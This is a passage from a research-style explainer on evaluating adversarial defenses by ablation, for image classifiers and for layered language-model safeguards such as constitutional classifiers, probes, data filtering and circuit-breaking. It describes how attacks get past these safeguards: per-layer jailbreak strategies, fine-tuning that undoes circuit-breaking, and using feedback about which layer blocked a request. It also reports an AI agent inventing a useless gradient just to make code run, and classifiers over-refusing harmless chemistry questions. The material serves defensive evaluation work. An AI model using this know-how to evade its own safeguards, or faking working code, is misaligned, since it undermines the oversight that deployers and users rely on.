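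The plain baseline also differs between papers. Pang and colleagues measured 48.51% under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training and no label smoothing. That is 4.2 points above Pan and Yao's figure. A designer who used Pang and colleagues' training recipe but copied Pan and Yao's baseline would start with a gain of about 4 points before adding anything new.

The TRADES loss keeps its small advantage in the matched comparison, but later alternative losses don't necessarily improve on it. One of these, MART, puts extra weight on images that the network gets wrong. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with each loss under the same recipe. MART beat TRADES by up to 0.6 points under some of the weaker attacks but trailed it by 1.1 points under AutoAttack.

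Adversarial weight perturbation, which also disturbs the network's weights during training, looks more promising. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) reports 55.32% accuracy under 20-step PGD for a TRADES model and 59.20% for one that adds this technique. The gain is 3.9 points under PGD and 3.2 under a second attack with a different loss. Both attacks are weaker than AutoAttack, and the paper used models that were already trained, so part of the difference could come from their settings.

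The result with unlabelled images suggests that extra data may matter more than any of these losses. Many leading models now train on synthetic sets of up to hundreds of millions of images. Pan and Yao banned extra data from their benchmark for this reason, and warn that such sets can make training and test images less distinct and make models look more robust than they are.

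## Turning the finding into an attack on the full defense

An ablation can suggest that a defense depends on one or two components, but breaking the defense requires images that stay within the perturbation limit and fool all the components together. The ablation helps the evaluator choose which components to leave out while searching for those images.

### The procedure

1. Choose a simplified pipeline. Keep the parts that decide the output, and remove or replace the ones that mainly obstruct the search.
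2. Attack the simplified pipeline and save several candidate images for each input, for example from different starting points or target classes.
3. Run every candidate through the unmodified full defense, with its original thresholds, settings and randomness. An input counts as broken only if a candidate succeeds here.
4. Inspect the candidates that fooled the simplified pipeline but failed on the full defense. Put the missing parts back one at a time and run the same image again, to see which part stops it.
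5. Add that part to the simplified pipeline, leave the others out, and attack the surviving inputs again.

Breaking the simplified pipeline proves nothing about the full defense, because the evaluator chose that pipeline for being easy to attack. An evaluator could remove every component and attack the undefended base model, which PGD nearly always breaks, and the result would be the same whether or not the defense built on that model works.

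However, an image that fools the full defense is an adversarial example no matter how the attacker found it. The simplified pipeline can therefore be a crude or even incorrect model of the defense, as long as the third step uses the full defense.

### An invented example

Suppose that a defense has a filter, a classifier and a detector, and the simplified pipeline is the classifier alone. The evaluator attacks 1,000 images and fools the classifier on 900 of them, then tests all 1,000 attacked images on the full defense:

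| | Fools the full defense | Fails on the full defense |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the classifier alone | 630 | 270 |
| Fails on the classifier alone | 20 | 80 |

If $s$ is the success rate on the simplified pipeline, $t$ the share of those successes that transfer, and $u$ the share of the failures that fool the full defense anyway, the success rate on the full defense is

$$s\,t + (1-s)\,u = 0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.65.$$

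The robust accuracy of the full defense is therefore at most 35%. An evaluator who reported the 90% success rate would have claimed 10%.

Next, the evaluator looks at the 270 images that fooled only the classifier. The detector rejects 240 of them, and the filter repairs the other 30. The detector is the main obstacle, so the evaluator adds it to the attack and leaves the filter out. This second attack fools the full defense on 280 of the 350 surviving images. Together the two attacks break 930 images, so robust accuracy is at most 7%.

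Recording success for each image matters just as much when there are several candidates per image. If an attacker makes ten candidates per image and 20% of all candidates transfer, the attack may have broken as few as 20% of the images, if all ten candidates worked on each of those, or as many as 100%, if two worked on each.

### The error-correcting-code ensemble

The 2019 ensemble with the unstable sigmoid and logarithm is a short example of leaving parts out. Each class has a codeword of zeros and ones, and a separate network learns to predict each digit. If the codeword is 0110 for cats and 1010 for dogs, the first network should output 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog. The ensemble picks the class whose codeword is closest to the networks' outputs, so a few wrong outputs shouldn't change the result.

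The designers had reported nearly 40% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image grey. They took the drop in accuracy as the limit increased as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that gradients were being masked, because accuracy should have fallen much further at that limit. The sigmoid and the logarithm caused the masking.

They removed both operations and replaced the cross-entropy loss with a margin loss. For a target class $t$ and raw class scores $z_i$, one common form is

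$$L_t(x') = \max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x').$$

The attack lowers $L_t$, and the target class has the highest score once $L_t$ is below zero. The loss compares the scores directly, so its gradient doesn't vanish when they are far apart. This attack reduced accuracy from the claimed 57% to below 20%.

To get below 5%, they targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starting points, ran each attack for 100 steps, and kept any image that succeeded along the way. This takes up to 4,500 steps per image.

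Tramèr and his co-authors treat the removed operations as having no mathematical effect. This is exactly true of their simplified formula, $\log(\exp(y))$, but only roughly true of the logarithm of a sigmoid, which levels off near zero for large positive inputs. Removing the sigmoid can also change the ensemble's decision. Suppose two classes have the codewords 111 and 000, and three networks give raw outputs of 10, −2 and −2. The sigmoid turns these into about 1.00, 0.12 and 0.12, which is closer to 000. If the simplified pipeline adds the raw outputs, the 10 outweighs the two −2s, and the pipeline chooses 111.

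The attacked images should therefore go back through the original ensemble. Tramèr and colleagues ran this kind of test on the generative classifier, but they don't say whether the 5% figure for this ensemble comes from one. The figure is probably sound, since the teams behind twelve of the thirteen defenses confirmed the results.

### When adversarial examples transfer

Transfer is reliable if the simplified pipeline and the full defense compute nearly the same function. Let $m(x')$ be the full defense's margin, meaning its score for the true class minus its highest score for a wrong class, and let $m'(x')$ be the same margin for the simplified pipeline. A negative margin means a wrong answer. If the two margins never differ by more than $\eta$ on the allowed images, then

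$$m'(x') < -\eta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m(x') < 0.$$

With $\eta = 2$, an attack that stops as soon as the simplified margin reaches −0.5 may fail on the full defense, while one that continues to −3 is certain to succeed. The attacker should therefore keep lowering the margin after the first success, unless the defense has a detector that rejects unusually confident predictions. In that case, a lower margin can make the image easier to detect.

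The two functions have to be close on attacked images, and agreement on clean images is poor evidence that they are. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 image classifier with an adversarially trained one of the same architecture, using 500 images that the models classified correctly before the attack. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, PGD fooled the ordinary model on every image, but only 0.4% of the resulting images fooled the adversarially trained model. When PGD attacked the adversarially trained model instead, 5.6% of the resulting images fooled the ordinary one.

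Tramèr and colleagues give a similar warning about independently trained substitutes. The k-Winners-Take-All paper made adversarial images on a separately trained copy of its network and called this the strongest black-box attack. But two networks with the same architecture can develop very different internal representations if they start from different random weights.

Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%. The claim for the ordinarily trained version of k-Winners-Take-All was 13.1%, so a transfer attack would have had to break more than 86.9% of the images to disprove it.

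A simplified pipeline avoids this problem if it keeps the full defense's weights, as it does when you remove a rounding step, fix a seed or soften a threshold. Tramèr and colleagues regard BPDA as an attack of this kind, since it replaces one operation with a similar one and keeps everything else. They also suggest, as an exercise, attacking a k-Winners-Take-All network that keeps more of its values and testing the resulting images on a sparser one.

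### Replacing a component with a cheaper one of the same kind

Some components, such as diffusion purifiers, change the image too much to leave out of the attack but are too slow to attack directly. Wang and colleagues tested whether a faster purifier could serve as a substitute in the attack. They put eight purifiers in front of the same ordinary ResNet-50, so the attacker knew the classifier exactly and only the purifier varied. Their substitute was a DDIM purifier with three denoising steps. They ran 40 steps of PGD through it, averaging each gradient over five random draws, and tested the resulting images on the other purifiers without any adjustment.

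The table gives the share of images that fooled the classifier behind each purifier, for three choices of simplified pipeline:

| Purifier in the full defense | Classifier with no purifier | Gaussian filter as stand-in | Three-step DDIM as stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31.4% | 99.8% | 94.2% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 39.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 7.8% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff (diffusion) | 5.0% | 7.8% | 58.0% |
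| SSNI (diffusion) | 6.2% | 16.2% | 91.2% |

The first column shows how little success on a simplified pipeline can mean. PGD fooled the bare classifier on every image, yet only 6.0% of those images fooled it behind DiffPure. A blurring filter was hardly better as a stand-in, although the attack on that pipeline also succeeded every time. The short diffusion purifier worked far better, with an average success rate of 79.5% over the eight purifiers. (The 80.4% in the paper's abstract also counts the classifier without a purifier.)

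Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to which pixel changes survive purification. A weak filter lets many changes through, and the attack relies on some that a stronger purifier would smooth away. A perturbation that gets through a strong purifier relies on fewer changes, and other purifiers tend to preserve those too.

The attack's success depended on the gradient as well as the choice of purifier. BPDA with the identity function succeeded only 15.8% of the time against DiffPure. Diffusion purifiers visibly alter even clean images, so the identity function approximates them poorly.

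Wang and colleagues state that every system classified the selected images correctly before the attack, but they also list clean accuracies of 87.0% for the mean filter and 95.2% for DiffPure. If those figures describe the same images, the model may have made most of the errors in DiffPure's 6.0% without any attack, though clean errors would not explain the 63.6%.

They repeated the experiment on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, and varied only its image encoder. Images made against the ordinary encoder, CLIP, caused wrong answers 35.0% of the time with that encoder and at most 0.6% of the time with three adversarially trained ones. Attacks transferred well between two of the adversarially trained encoders, FARE and SimCLIP. Images made against FARE succeeded 11.6% of the time on SimCLIP, compared with 12.8% for a direct attack. Attacks transferred between FARE and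 the third, TeCoA, succeeded only about half as often as direct attacks.

The paper's subtitle claims that "one breach exposes the family", which fits the purifiers reasonably well, at least if the attacker has the classifier. The claim is too strong for adversarially trained classifiers, where an average of 5.8% of attacks transferred from one to another. An evaluator who wants a substitute for part of a defense should measure how well attacks on the substitute transfer to the real part before relying on it, even if the two have similar designs.

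### Deciding which parts to include

The two recommendations from Tramèr and colleagues, to attack the full defense and to target its important parts, leave open what to do with any given component. The choice depends on how much it changes the defense's answer and whether the attack can get a useful gradient through it:

| | Useful gradient | No useful gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the answer on many attacked images | Include it | Keep it in the forward pass and use a stand-in backwards, or replace it with a cheaper part of the same kind |
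| Rarely changes the answer | Include it if it is fast | Leave it out |

The sparse Fourier transform belongs in the top left cell, because the compression repaired many ordinary adversarial images and was already differentiable. The logarithm in the error-correcting-code ensemble belongs in the bottom right. If the evaluator can't tell where a component belongs, starting without it is better. Tramèr and his co-authors added complexity only when a simpler attack had failed, because a simple attack's failure is easier to diagnose.

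In some defenses almost nothing can go. A 2019 defense for speech recognition transcribes a whole recording, then transcribes its opening part separately. If the second transcript doesn't match the start of the first, the defense rejects the recording. In the hardest version, the length of the opening part is random, between 20% and 80% of the recording. An attack on the speech recogniser alone has no reason to make the two transcripts agree, so Tramèr and colleagues attacked both at once with the loss

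$$L\big(f(x'), t\big) + L\big(f(x'_{\text{pre}}), t_{\text{pre}}\big),$$

where $x'_{\text{pre}}$ is the opening part of the altered recording, $t$ is the phrase the attacker wants, and $t_{\text{pre}}$ is the start of that phrase. They took $t_{\text{pre}}$ from the desired phrase because the current transcript keeps changing during the attack, and the two halves of the loss would then have pulled against each other.

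They simplified only the random length. They attacked three fixed lengths together, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the recording, and the resulting attacks also worked at the lengths in between. Every attack produced the desired phrase and passed the detector. The median distortion rose from 41 without the defense to 46 with it, on a scale of 65,536 levels. The designers had tried a very similar loss, but their attack sometimes failed even with no limit on distortion, which suggests they ran it incorrectly.

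### Searching for the simplified pipeline automatically

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, replied with Adaptive AutoAttack, a program that automates part of the work. It treats a defense as a graph of operations and looks for a version that is easier to attack, in two ways:

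- It removes an operation if the input and output have the same dimensions, whatever the operation does.
- It applies BPDA to an operation. The stand-in is either the identity function or one of two small networks that learn to imitate the operation.

The program tries these changes with a standard attack and keeps the version that gives the best results. It then searches over attacks, settings and loss functions to build a sequence of three attacks, each run on the images that the earlier attacks failed on. To save time, it tries 64 candidate attacks on 100 images, discards the weakest and tests the rest on more images. It makes every adversarial image using the simplified version but checks it on the original model, as in the third step of the procedure above.

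Yao and colleagues tested the program on 24 defended models. It found 3.0 to 50.8 percentage points more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on ten of them and gave similar results on the others. For five leading adversarially trained models, the two tools' results differed by at most 0.1 points.

Yao and colleagues report a result that amounts to an automatic ablation. They added JPEG compression and a "reverse sigmoid", an output layer that distorts the model's probabilities, to a model with about 5.2% robust accuracy. The combination's robust accuracy was 15.27% under AutoAttack but 5.24% under Adaptive AutoAttack, mainly because Adaptive AutoAttack removed the reverse sigmoid. The two added parts therefore contributed almost no robustness.

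The rule about dimensions prevents the program from removing some components. For example, thermometer encoding turns one number per pixel into many, so the program can only replace it with a stand-in. The best stand-in depends on the component. For thermometer encoding, the identity function left 18.5% accuracy and the larger of the two imitating networks left 3.7%. For a defense with JPEG compression, the identity function worked better, leaving 9.6% accuracy compared with 14.9% for the larger network, which had overfitted to its limited training data.

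The program had mixed results compared with attacks designed by hand. Against "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", it reduced accuracy to 3.07%, while the binary search by Tramèr and colleagues had reduced it to 0%. Against another detector, a sequence of eight attacks reduced accuracy to 26.87%, lower than the 31.6% that the detector's designers had reached.

The time limit for each attack can matter more than the search. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, the program first measured 63.56% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All network, close to AutoAttack's 64.91%. With a longer time limit for each attack, it measured 17.70%, but the search took 38 hours instead of under two. An evaluator who ran only the shorter search would have had no sign that it overstated the network's robustness.

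Yao and colleagues accept that their collection of attacks is incomplete and that experts will still have to invent new kinds. But their program automates much of the trial and error, including the choice of what to remove, so it makes sense to run it before designing an attack by hand. If a defense survives the program, the right attack may have been missing from the collection or taken too long.

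### AI agents as attackers

A language model that can read and write code might do some things that a fixed search cannot, such as work out why a gradient is useless. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 51 defenses in their original research code and 24 rewritten for a Google self-study course to be easy to analyse. An AI agent gets the code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within the perturbation limit. It succeeds if the defense's accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy. A perfect score may be impossible, because a good adversarially trained model's accuracy may not fall that far under any known attack.

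The agent worked in four stages: run the defense, make it differentiable, try a single gradient step, then extend this to a full iterative attack. Using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it completed these stages on 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 research defenses, respectively. Making the defense differentiable is much the same task as building a simplified pipeline, and the agent usually failed there because a component had no obvious differentiable replacement. In one case it invented a gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels, which let the code run but gave the attack no useful direction. When a defense masked its gradients, the agent never found the right fix.

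Some failures had more to do with software than with adversarial examples. None of the models broke any of the 16 defenses written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that version doesn't have. Success on the tidy, rewritten defenses also didn't reliably predict success on research code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 rewritten defenses and Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke only 13, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on the research code.

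The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports higher success rates. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defenses, compared with 13% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the rewritten ones. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

Agents have since designed new attacks on language models, a related problem. In *Claudini* (2026), agents started from a library of existing attacks and repeatedly proposed, tested and revised new ones without human help. Their best algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods. A script scored each attempt for the agents under a fixed computing budget. An evaluator can give an agent the same kind of feedback on an image defense by scoring every candidate attack on the full, unmodified defense. This also prevents the agent from getting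 credit for breaking only a simplified version.

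## Measuring each layer of a language model's safeguards

A company that runs a language model can protect it in layers. The company can filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, check each prompt with an input classifier, and check each answer with an output classifier. A prompt that gets a harmful answer despite these layers is called a jailbreak. An evaluator can ablate the layers much like the parts of an image defense. The evaluator can switch off either classifier, but needs a separately trained model to test safety training or data filtering.

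### What changes from images to text

Text is made of discrete units, so an attacker can't nudge a prompt in the direction of a gradient. *Position* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) argues that this makes automated search inefficient, and that the best attacks often come from human experts. Few evaluators can afford to hire experts again for every variant, so an ablation may reuse prompts written against one version of the system. Weak attacks overstate robustness as much here as they did for images. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) re-evaluated 12 defenses, most of which had attack success near zero in their original evaluations, and found that adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

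Attacks on language models also have no perturbation limit $\epsilon$. For images, the limit keeps the correct answer fixed, since replacing a cat with a dog isn't an attack. A language model should withhold a dangerous answer whatever the prompt, so researchers usually allow any prompt. The evaluator therefore can't raise $\epsilon$ to check that an attack works, but can still try the attack on the model with every safeguard removed.

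A misclassified image is easy to recognise, but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgement. Researchers usually use another language model, called a grader, to do this. Rando and his co-authors warn that a grader can make an output filter that resembles it look better than it is. Suppose the filter misses 10 harmful answers out of 100, and the grader wrongly labels 8 of those 10 as harmless. The measured attack success rate would be 2% instead of the true 10%. An ablation would then overstate the filter's contribution by 8 percentage points because of the grader's errors.

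Refusals of harmless requests are the equivalent of an image detector's false positives. Evaluating each variant requires both its attack success rate and the share of harmless requests it refuses. The comparison is fairest when that share is the same for all variants.

### An ablation of safety training and two classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested safeguards that Anthropic built for its Claude models. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, called a constitution, and had a language model generate training examples from it. They trained an input classifier and an output classifier on those examples. The output classifier checks an answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

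Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a dangerous field. They knew the system's design and were given ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively participated, for an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's.

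Sharma and colleagues then took a random 10% of the prompts from this programme and ran them on four variants:

| Layers present | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None (a model trained only to be helpful) | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

They conclude that the classifiers protect the model far better than safety training alone. The table supports this for these prompts, but it shows the layers added in only one order. The input classifier accounts for 12 points and the output classifier for 1.5, partly because only 2% was left for the output classifier to reduce. Without a variant that has the output classifier but no input classifier, we can't tell how much each would do alone.

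The participants wrote their prompts to get past the full system, so their thousands of hours of effort tested only that system. The other rows show how well the same prompts transfer to weaker systems. Sharma and colleagues think the 16% in the top row is low because many participants had changed the meaning of the question to avoid the classifiers. Somebody who attacked the safety-trained model directly would probably have succeeded much more than 14% of the time.

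A second test in the same paper supports that guess. It used automatically generated attacks about chemical weapons, after discarding any that failed on a model without safety training. The remaining attacks succeeded against the safety-trained model 86% of the time, and adding a newer pair of classifiers reduced this to under 5%. That is a drop of over 81 percentage points, compared with 13.5 in the first test, but proportions are the better comparison because the starting rates differ so much. The classifiers stopped at least 94% of the attacks that had beaten safety training in this test, and about 96% in the first.

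The grader compared each answer with a list of expected details, so long answers full of general technical information could score well. Sharma and colleagues believe that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than those of an unprotected model. The programme also revealed that the deployment code had let some text through after the output classifier had flagged it, a fault that testing the classifiers alone would have missed.

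### What the classifiers cost

The system that participants attacked would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, which is too much for any company to deploy it. Refusing 44% of prompts at random would have lowered attack success from 14% to about 8%, so the fall to 0.5% shows that the system refused attacks more often than ordinary prompts. The ablation includes no refusal rate for the variant with only the input classifier, so readers can't tell which classifier caused most of the refusals.

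On 5,000 real conversations, the newer classifiers from the chemical-weapons test raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. They also increased the computation required by 23.7%. The rise in refusals was much larger on harmless chemistry questions from users, where the model itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. An ablation should therefore measure refusals on harmless requests close to the forbidden subject as well as on everyday traffic.

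### Attacking each version afresh

In Anthropic's next study, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran a new round of human attacks on each of four designs instead of replaying old prompts. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack drew answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

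| Design | Vulnerabilities found / queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 / 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and answer together | 2 / 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one if needed | 5 / 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
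| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 1 / 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The change from the first design to the second is the most informative part of the table. Cunningham and colleagues found that separate classifiers for prompts and answers missed the same attacks, because a prompt and an answer can each look harmless when read alone. Making either classifier stricter would not have fixed this. Their replacement reads the prompt and answer together, and they credit it with halving the vulnerability rate.

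The probe in the last design is a simple classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations, which the model has to compute anyway. On about 7,000 saved attack conversations, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with a classifier's also took less compute and stopped more attacks than averaging two classifiers' scores. Cunningham and his co-authors attribute this to the probe picking up different signals.

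The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the designs firmly. At the first design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce an average of about 3.7 vulnerabilities, but there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Between rounds, the researchers also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the rewards, and changed both the model being guarded and the models they used to build the classifiers. The table is good enough for a company choosing between the four whole systems, but it doesn't show how much each part contributed to the improvement, as an ablation would.

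### Filtered training data with and without another safeguard

Classifiers help only if the company runs the model. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave out the classifiers and train the model further. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested two safeguards that stay in the weights. The first was filtering biology that could help someone make a weapon out of the training data. The second was circuit-breaking, which is applied after the main training and scrambles the model's internal activations on dangerous subjects.

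O'Brien and colleagues trained a new 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on each version of the training data, using 550 billion tokens (word fragments) of text each time. The stronger filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. The researchers then tested the models with quiz questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-choice quiz, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

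| Test | Filtering alone | Circuit-breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample questions and answers in the prompt | Partly resists | Resists better | Resists |
| Further training on the filtered subject | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Gives way much sooner | Resists |
| A passage containing the answer in the prompt | Fails | Resists | Resists |
| Further training, then the passage | Fails | Fails | Fails |

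O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering withstood about 300 million tokens of further training, more than ten times as much as existing methods applied after training. They say filtering keeps the knowledge out of the model, while circuit-breaking stops the model from using knowledge that someone supplies. Further training quickly undid circuit-breaking, even when the text was harmless and unrelated.

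Which layer matters more depends on the attack. Removing the filter weakens the safeguards most against further training, and removing circuit-breaking weakens them most when the prompt contains the answer. The last row shows that a model can resist two attacks separately and still fail when someone combines them.

Unlike a classifier, which may block harmless requests, filtering may remove harmless knowledge from the model. O'Brien and colleagues checked for this with tests of general knowledge and of ordinary high-school and college biology, and found no overall loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

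### Why miss rates can't simply be multiplied

As with the image detectors, multiplying miss rates assumes that the layers fail independently. For two layers that each miss 10% of attacks, it gives a combined miss rate of 1%. But the attacks that the first layer misses may well be harder than average for the second to catch, which would make the combined rate higher than 1%.

| Of the 100 attacks the first layer misses, the second also misses | Combined miss rate |
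|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 10 (independent) | 1% |
| 55 | 5.5% |
| 100 | 10% |

Each layer's own miss rate is 10% in every row, so those two figures alone can't tell us which row is right. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that see the same prompts:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the separate miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses. With both rates at 10%, this comes to $0.01 + 0.09\rho$, so a correlation of 0.5 gives the 5.5% in the table.

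The layers don't need a common design to be correlated. Suppose 90% of attacks are easy to catch and each layer misses 2% of them, while 10% are hard and each layer misses 82%. Each layer still misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, together they miss

$$0.9 \times 0.02^2 + 0.1 \times 0.82^2 \approx 6.8\%.$$

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks on AI agents' actions, such as deleting a database, miss the same cases. On 560 actions that the checks should have blocked, two language-model judges each missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same action 1.1% of the time, but both missed 5.2%. A layer of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% on its own. The rules and one of the judges both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Nobody was adapting attacks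 to the checks, so these figures may not hold against an attacker who does.

Yang also shows that a layer's own score is a poor guide to its value. Adding more rules cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting a referral to a human as a miss. But when the layer was combined with any three of the four judges, the combination stopped exactly the same actions with or without the new rules, because the judges already caught what those rules caught.

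In the ablation by Sharma and colleagues, each layer's miss rate is calculated only on attacks that beat the earlier layers, so the rates can be multiplied. Of the 14% of attacks that succeeded before the classifiers were applied, about one seventh got past the input classifier, and a quarter of those got past the output classifier, so $14\% \times \tfrac{1}{7} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 0.5\%$. That quarter is the output classifier's miss rate on attacks that had already beaten the earlier layers, not on attacks in general.

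The formula also stops working if the attacker writes a different prompt for each layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three measurements: attacking each layer alone, giving two layers the same prompt, and attacking the assembled system. Results from the first don't set a limit on results from the second, and neither predicts the third, partly because one layer can change the text the next one receives. They tested seven safeguards on a small open model. Wherever the data allowed a clear comparison, combining the separate measurements underestimated how many attacks got through the assembled system.

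Alotaibi and Ahmed also underestimated how many harmless requests the system would refuse. From the separate measurements, they expected 60%, but the assembled seven-layer system refused 83%. Refusals accumulate because any one layer can block a request. Two layers that each wrongly refuse 2% of harmless requests will together refuse between 2% and 4% if neither affects the other, so the evaluator has to measure this on the assembled system too.

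### What the attacker learns from a block

If a system reveals which layer blocked a request, rather than only that the request was blocked, an attacker can work on one layer at a time. Similarly, if a lock has two dials with 100 positions each, someone who learns only whether it has opened may need 10,000 tries, while someone who can tell when each dial is right needs at most 200.

Feedback therefore changes how much each layer appears to contribute. Removing one dial cuts the maximum number of tries by 9,900 without feedback but by only 100 with it. Without feedback, most of the dial's contribution comes from the attacker being unable to tell when the other dial is right. With real safeguards, changing a prompt to get past one layer may trigger another, in which case feedback helps the attacker less.

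Testing without feedback is realistic if the deployed system gives none, while testing with it shows how much protection would remain if attackers could tell the layers apart. Hours of attacker effort aren't comparable between the two kinds of test, so every variant in an ablation should give attackers the same feedback. Sharma and colleagues told participants which answers in their first submission had scored well enough, then allowed one more try. They consider this cautious because a real attacker without expertise would struggle to judge the answers.

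The evaluator needs a record of every layer's decision on every attack, even if the attackers never see it. Suppose an input classifier blocks 90 of 100 attacks, and the output classifier would also block 90, including 85 of the same ones. If logging stops at the first block, the log will show 90 blocks for the input classifier and only 5 for the output classifier, although either would have blocked 90 alone. To count all the attacks the output classifier would block, the evaluator has to let the model answer the blocked prompts in a closed test and run the output classifier on those answers.
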